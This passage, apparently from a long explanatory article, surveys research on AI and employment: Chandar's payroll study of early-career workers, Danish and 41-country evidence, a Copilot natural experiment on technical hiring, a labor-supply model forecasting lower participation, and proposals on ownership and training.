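The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than less-exposed ones. Recent changes to the survey's weights distort comparisons between years, but counting respondents without weights raises the overall gap only to 4.7 points. These results suggest that the gap in white-collar industries is real and that 19% is too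 high for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extrapolating that figure and note that young people missing from ADP's firms may have found work at firms outside the sample.

The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched Danish administrative records to surveys that asked workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but as Iscenko and Curto Millet stress, the Danish analysis indicates that AI was not the cause. A September 2025 update found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that adopted AI and firms that did not.

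In the October essay, Chandar took the result seriously and suggested that labor market institutions, the measure of adoption or the statistical methods might explain the difference. Timing may also matter, because the Danish data he described ran only through 2024, the year the American within-firm decline first became significant. And if firms that have not adopted AI also hold back on hiring because they expect to need fewer juniors, comparing them with adopters will miss the effect. Still, the Danish result shows that young workers' employment can fall in the AI years for other reasons, and the payroll study can't rule that out in the United States.

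Chandar and his coauthors do not claim to have ruled out other explanations. Their paper describes its findings as "early, descriptive indicators" and not causal estimates, and Chandar's July 2026 slides label them "Correlations, not causal." To test for a causal effect, Chandar proposes a field experiment much like those at Uber, in which an AI company could offer subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms and follow their hiring for months or years.

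### The Canaries Dashboard

In a June 2026 research note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) introduced the Canaries Dashboard, which it runs with ADP Research. The dashboard provides monthly updates of the study's main employment comparisons by age, exposure to AI and type of AI usage. At launch it covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022.

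The July 2026 update added a comparison by gender. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had shrunk by 4.5% a year for early-career women and 2.5% a year for men of the same age. Women's employment also grew more slowly than men's in the least exposed fifth, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the occupations women work in. In the sample, 65% of women were in the two most exposed fifths, compared with about 51% of men.

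The dashboard does not adjust for interest rates, education or anything else. Its sample also changes each month, because the lab moves forward the five-year window in which a firm must appear. A small shift between updates may therefore reflect a change in which firms are included. The lab plans to expand and reweight the sample.

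## Research across 41 countries and views on the future of work

The payroll study covers one country and compares occupations without data on which firms had adopted AI. Chandar listed both problems among 14 open questions in the October 2025 essay and has since researched several of those questions.

### Gaps in the evidence

Chandar knew of only two studies of AI and employment outside the United States, the Danish study and one by Bouke Klein Teeselink, which found that entry-level hiring had fallen at exposed British firms. He especially wanted evidence from countries where many people work in exposed jobs such as call centers. Studies have since covered more countries, but their findings conflict. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden, along with other studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language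 models arrived.

It was also unclear how many firms had adopted AI. A US Census survey put the share near 10%, while an index of business subscriptions from the payments company Ramp put it at 44%. Only 16% of firms replied to the Census survey, and it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services," so a retailer whose office staff used chatbots all day might have answered no. Chandar wanted a continuous index of how much each firm uses AI, based on its AI spending, its number of users or the amount of text it sends through the models.

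Newer surveys suggest that request is sensible. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. By the winter of 2025–26, 69% of their businesses had adopted AI, with small effects on employment so far. When most firms have adopted AI, asking whether a firm uses it no longer distinguishes one with a few subscriptions from one that has reorganized its work.

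*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) comes closer to what Chandar asked for. It links records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, to workers' roles and what they use it for. Its worker-level sample six months after adoption includes over 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. Early-career workers used ChatGPT Enterprise especially heavily, which could reflect automation as easily as complementary use.

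Chandar also asked which jobs will grow, whether AI can make retraining faster, and whether a displaced receptionist and a displaced software developer should both become nurses. A shortage of workers is by itself a poor guide to which job to retrain for. It may reflect licensing rules, scarce expertise or people's dislike of the work, and AI may later be able to do the job too.

Chandar argued that good employment data should be open to everyone, not only to researchers with industry partnerships like the one with ADP. He signed a letter asking the Department of Labor for this.

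### A natural experiment with Copilot

Chandar's ideal test would have offered randomly chosen firms discounts on AI subscriptions, starting in the early days of AI. It is too late for that now because most firms already use AI in some form, so a discount would mainly test the effect of heavier use.

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) used a natural experiment, a set of circumstances that works somewhat like random assignment. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that account for 38% of the US programming workforce. These firms review their software purchases on schedules they set in advance. Firms whose reviews fell soon after Copilot's launch had an earlier chance to buy it, and that timing should have little to do with their hiring plans.

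After one year, Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% at the firms that adopted it because of a review. The slowdown was concentrated in the junior roles that involved the most coding. Adoption had no detectable effect on departures or on total technical headcount, but a study could easily miss a small change in headcount. For example, a firm with 1,000 technical staff that normally hires 30 people a quarter would hire about 21, and after four such quarters its technical staff would be only about 3.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

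This is better causal evidence than anything in the payroll study, though it covers only one tool and one kind of work. Raymond and Dillon also found that early adopters had been hiring more than other firms before Copilot existed, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would be biased.

### The 41-country study

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Klein Teeselink, an academic at King's College London, had already studied postings in 39 countries with Daniel Carey. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), he and Carey found that two jobs equally exposed to AI can fare very differently depending on which of their tasks AI can do. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many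 tasks exposed to automation.

The new study counts a company as an adopter if it advertises jobs that involve using generative AI. Job advertisements exist in many countries where nobody has surveyed firms, but a company can use AI heavily without mentioning it in its job advertisements. Chandar made the same criticism of earlier studies that relied on postings in his October essay.

A company may also adopt AI because of its own staffing, such as when it is growing quickly or can't find enough juniors. Its mix of workers would then have changed even without AI. Looking at foreign affiliates reduces this problem. If a German company adopts AI, its office in Brazil may well get the same tools even though nothing in the Brazilian labor market prompted the purchase. Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare such affiliates over time with similar ones that serve as controls.

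They combine this comparison with an instrument, a source of variation that pushes some firms toward adoption for reasons unrelated to their staffing. In a multinational, a decision at a distant headquarters is the obvious kind of push. An instrument must noticeably change adoption, and it must affect staffing only through adoption. In the simplest case, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of adoption = change in junior share due to the push ÷ change in adoption due to the push

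If the push raises adoption among affiliates by 40 percentage points and lowers their average junior share by 1 point, the effect on an affiliate that adopts because of the push is a drop of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points.

Hidden adopters can distort this calculation. If advertisements reveal only half of the affiliates that adopted because of the push, adoption appears to rise by 20 points instead of 40, and the estimated effect doubles to 5 points.

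Researchers can use data to test whether an instrument changes adoption, but they can't fully rule out that it affects staffing in other ways. A headquarters that adopts AI may also move junior work to a cheaper country or change its remote-work rules everywhere. Remote work is a serious concern. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data on 243 million hires and 407 million job postings from four English-speaking countries. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predicted about the same drop in the junior share of new hires by 2025, around 5 percentage points for a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

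Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that the junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of adopting companies relative to the controls. Most of the decline came from growth in senior employment, and little from a fall in junior employment.

For example, an affiliate with 40 juniors and 60 seniors has a junior share of 40%. If it hires 20 more seniors, it grows by 20% and the junior share falls to one third (40 ÷ 120), although no junior has lost a job. If it instead loses 10 juniors and doesn't replace them, it shrinks by 10% and the share also falls to one third (30 ÷ 90).

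The American payroll pattern looks more like the second affiliate's, since employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell by about 11%. But that figure covers only exposed occupations, whereas an affiliate's junior share covers all its jobs. For example, an affiliate with 20 juniors in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs could move to 17 in exposed jobs and 23 in others. Junior employment in exposed jobs would fall by 15%, but the total number of juniors would stay at 40.

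The 41-country results hint at something like this. Senior employment shifted toward exposed occupations, and the point estimates (the best single guesses) suggest that junior employment shifted away from them. But the evidence for juniors is weak, and their employment may not have shifted. Seniority also differs from age, since a 40-year-old who changes careers may hold a junior job.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached a more negative result with a similar measure of adoption. Using résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, they found that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to non-adopters. Chandar had pointed out in the October essay that adopters in their data differed somewhat from other firms before they adopted AI. The foreign-affiliate design guards against that problem better. Still, affiliates of multinationals are unusual firms,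 and American employers may have reacted differently.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink also use a model to split the change in demand for each type of worker into two parts. In simplified form:

growth in junior jobs = P + J
growth in senior jobs = P + S

P is a productivity effect that all workers at the firm share. If AI lowers costs, the firm can sell more and needs more workers of every kind. J and S are the effects of changes in the tasks that juniors and seniors do, and they are negative when AI takes over more tasks than workers gain.

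If senior employment grows by 10% and junior employment stays flat, P might be zero, with S at 10% and J at zero. Or P might be 4%, with S at 6% and J at −4%. In the second case, AI is taking work from juniors, but the firm's growth hides it. Subtracting junior growth from senior growth cancels P and leaves a gap of 10 points in both cases, so we can't tell from the gap alone which case is right.

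The model-based results suggest modest productivity gains. If P is positive and junior employment barely changed, J must be slightly negative, which favors the second reading. Total employment also appears to have grown modestly at adopting affiliates. Some of that growth could have displaced employment at competitors, so it doesn't show that AI raised employment in any country as a whole.

### A forecast of fewer jobs

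Chandar expects AI to cause net job losses in the long run, which may seem inconsistent with the modest growth at adopting firms. The Wall Street Journal asked a panel of economists how AI would affect the economy and published the results on June 9, 2026, as *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026). Five expected net job losses, eight expected no change and two expected net growth. The five who expected losses were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers. They also expected AI to replace workers more than complement them, and to reduce demand for white-collar work. Everyone who answered expected AI to raise productivity.

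Chandar explained the forecast in the essay *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. The survey question gave no time horizon and didn't define net job loss. Chandar took net job loss to mean a fall in the labor force participation rate of prime-age adults (the share who work or are looking for work) over roughly 50 years. An economist thinking of the next decade could agree with all of Chandar's reasoning and still answer "no change."

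The forecast also holds all else equal, so it leaves out any event that could change the world's current path, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a future ban on data centers. Chandar says some such change is certain, and he would hesitate to bet much money on the forecast. He regards it as a way to explain a simple model of the economy.

In that model, people work less mainly because they can afford to. Technology has always removed some jobs, such as those of telephone operators, but demand for labor has grown anyway because people remained essential to other parts of production. Chandar expects human input to stay fundamental. The supply of labor changes instead, and higher pay affects it in two opposite ways. Richer people can afford more leisure (the income effect), but each hour off work costs them more in lost pay (the substitution effect).

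Income from capital, such as rent, dividends or a government payment, makes people richer without raising their hourly pay. It therefore has an income effect but no substitution effect. Chandar gives the example of European aristocrats in the 18th and 19th centuries, who lived on rents from land and had little reason to work.

A standard textbook model shows how much this matters. Suppose someone has T hours a week to divide between work and leisure, earns a wage w, and receives N dollars a week without working. If the person values consumption and leisure with logarithmic utility, and a is the weight on consumption, the best number of working hours is

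h = aT − (1 − a) × N/w

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With T = 100 and a = 0.4, someone with no other income works 40 hours at any wage, because the income and substitution effects of a raise exactly cancel. At $30 an hour, an extra $1,000 a week from capital cuts this to 20 hours, and $2,000 cuts it to zero. But if the wage then doubles to $60, the person goes back to 20 hours. People stop working only if their other income grows enough relative to their wages.

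In Chandar's own thought experiment, everyone receives $1 million a year. In the textbook model, the person above would then work only for more than about $288 an hour. Chandar adds that a government could pay the million only to people who work 40 hours a week, and that many people would then work 40 hours; the outcome thus depends on policy as well as technology.

History only partly supports Chandar's forecast that labor force participation will fall. Workers in Western countries put in around 40% more hours in the mid-19th century than they do now, which suggests that income effects have usually outweighed substitution effects. But people mostly shortened their hours rather than leaving work. Prime-age participation in the United States has been roughly flat for 25 years, and the share of households with children that have at least one working adult has stayed near 90% for decades. For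 participation to fall as he predicts, ordinary households would need far more capital income or public support than they have today.

Chandar gives several reasons why the forecast could be wrong. Bottlenecks that only humans can clear might keep AI from making the economy rich enough for most households to stop depending on wages. People might like working for its own sake, especially if work comes to resemble leisure. Or new goods might be so attractive that people want more money even after meeting their needs.

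Chandar worries more about a bad transition to AI than about its long-run outcome. The economist Danny Yagan found that the people and regions hit hardest by the Great Recession suffered lasting damage, and other researchers have found similar harm from industrial robots and trade competition. Chandar thinks that if AI improves faster than displaced workers can find durable new jobs, the political disruption could change the long-run outcome too.

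### Ownership, training and learning

The forecast is cheerful only if most people get some of the income from capital. Chandar expects ownership to spread as capital becomes more valuable, and wants governments to make it easy to own assets that AI will make more valuable. A reader of the essay objected that share prices rise as soon as investors expect those gains, so most of the benefit goes to people who already own shares. The reader concluded that governments would have to own the shares. The objection is strong, because easier access to a brokerage account does little for someone with no savings, and people who buy after prices have risen can expect only an ordinary return.

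Chandar argues that companies train too few young people in entry-level jobs because trained workers can leave. Suppose training costs $20,000 and adds $30,000 to what a worker produces over the following years, but the firm expects to keep only half of that gain. It would spend $20,000 to get $15,000, so it doesn't train anyone, even though society would have gained a net $10,000. This is a reason for public support of training even if AI turns out to have contributed little to the decline in junior hiring.

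Chandar's main hope is that AI will help people learn. In *Learning is Augmentation*, Chandar suggests that reaching the level of a high school graduate might take less than 18 years, and that changing careers could become much easier. Chandar calls the result a "career lattice," which Stern Strategy Group describes as people moving sideways between fields and building skills across them instead of climbing a single ladder. For now, Chandar advises students to build things with AI tools and practice strategic thinking. Chandar expects AI to be slower to master strategic thinking, social interaction and physical work.

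*Catalyzing early-career potential in the AI era* (Wiley, 2026) reports that at a Stanford meeting in April 2026, Chandar and the other payroll researchers likewise urged that young workers develop tacit knowledge. That advice is hard to follow for anyone who can't get a first job. The lattice has a similar problem if the 41-country results hold up, because the jobs that grew at adopting firms were mostly senior. AI tutoring would have to give people some of the judgment that employers now expect from experience, and the October essay lists whether personalized AI learning works at all as an open question.
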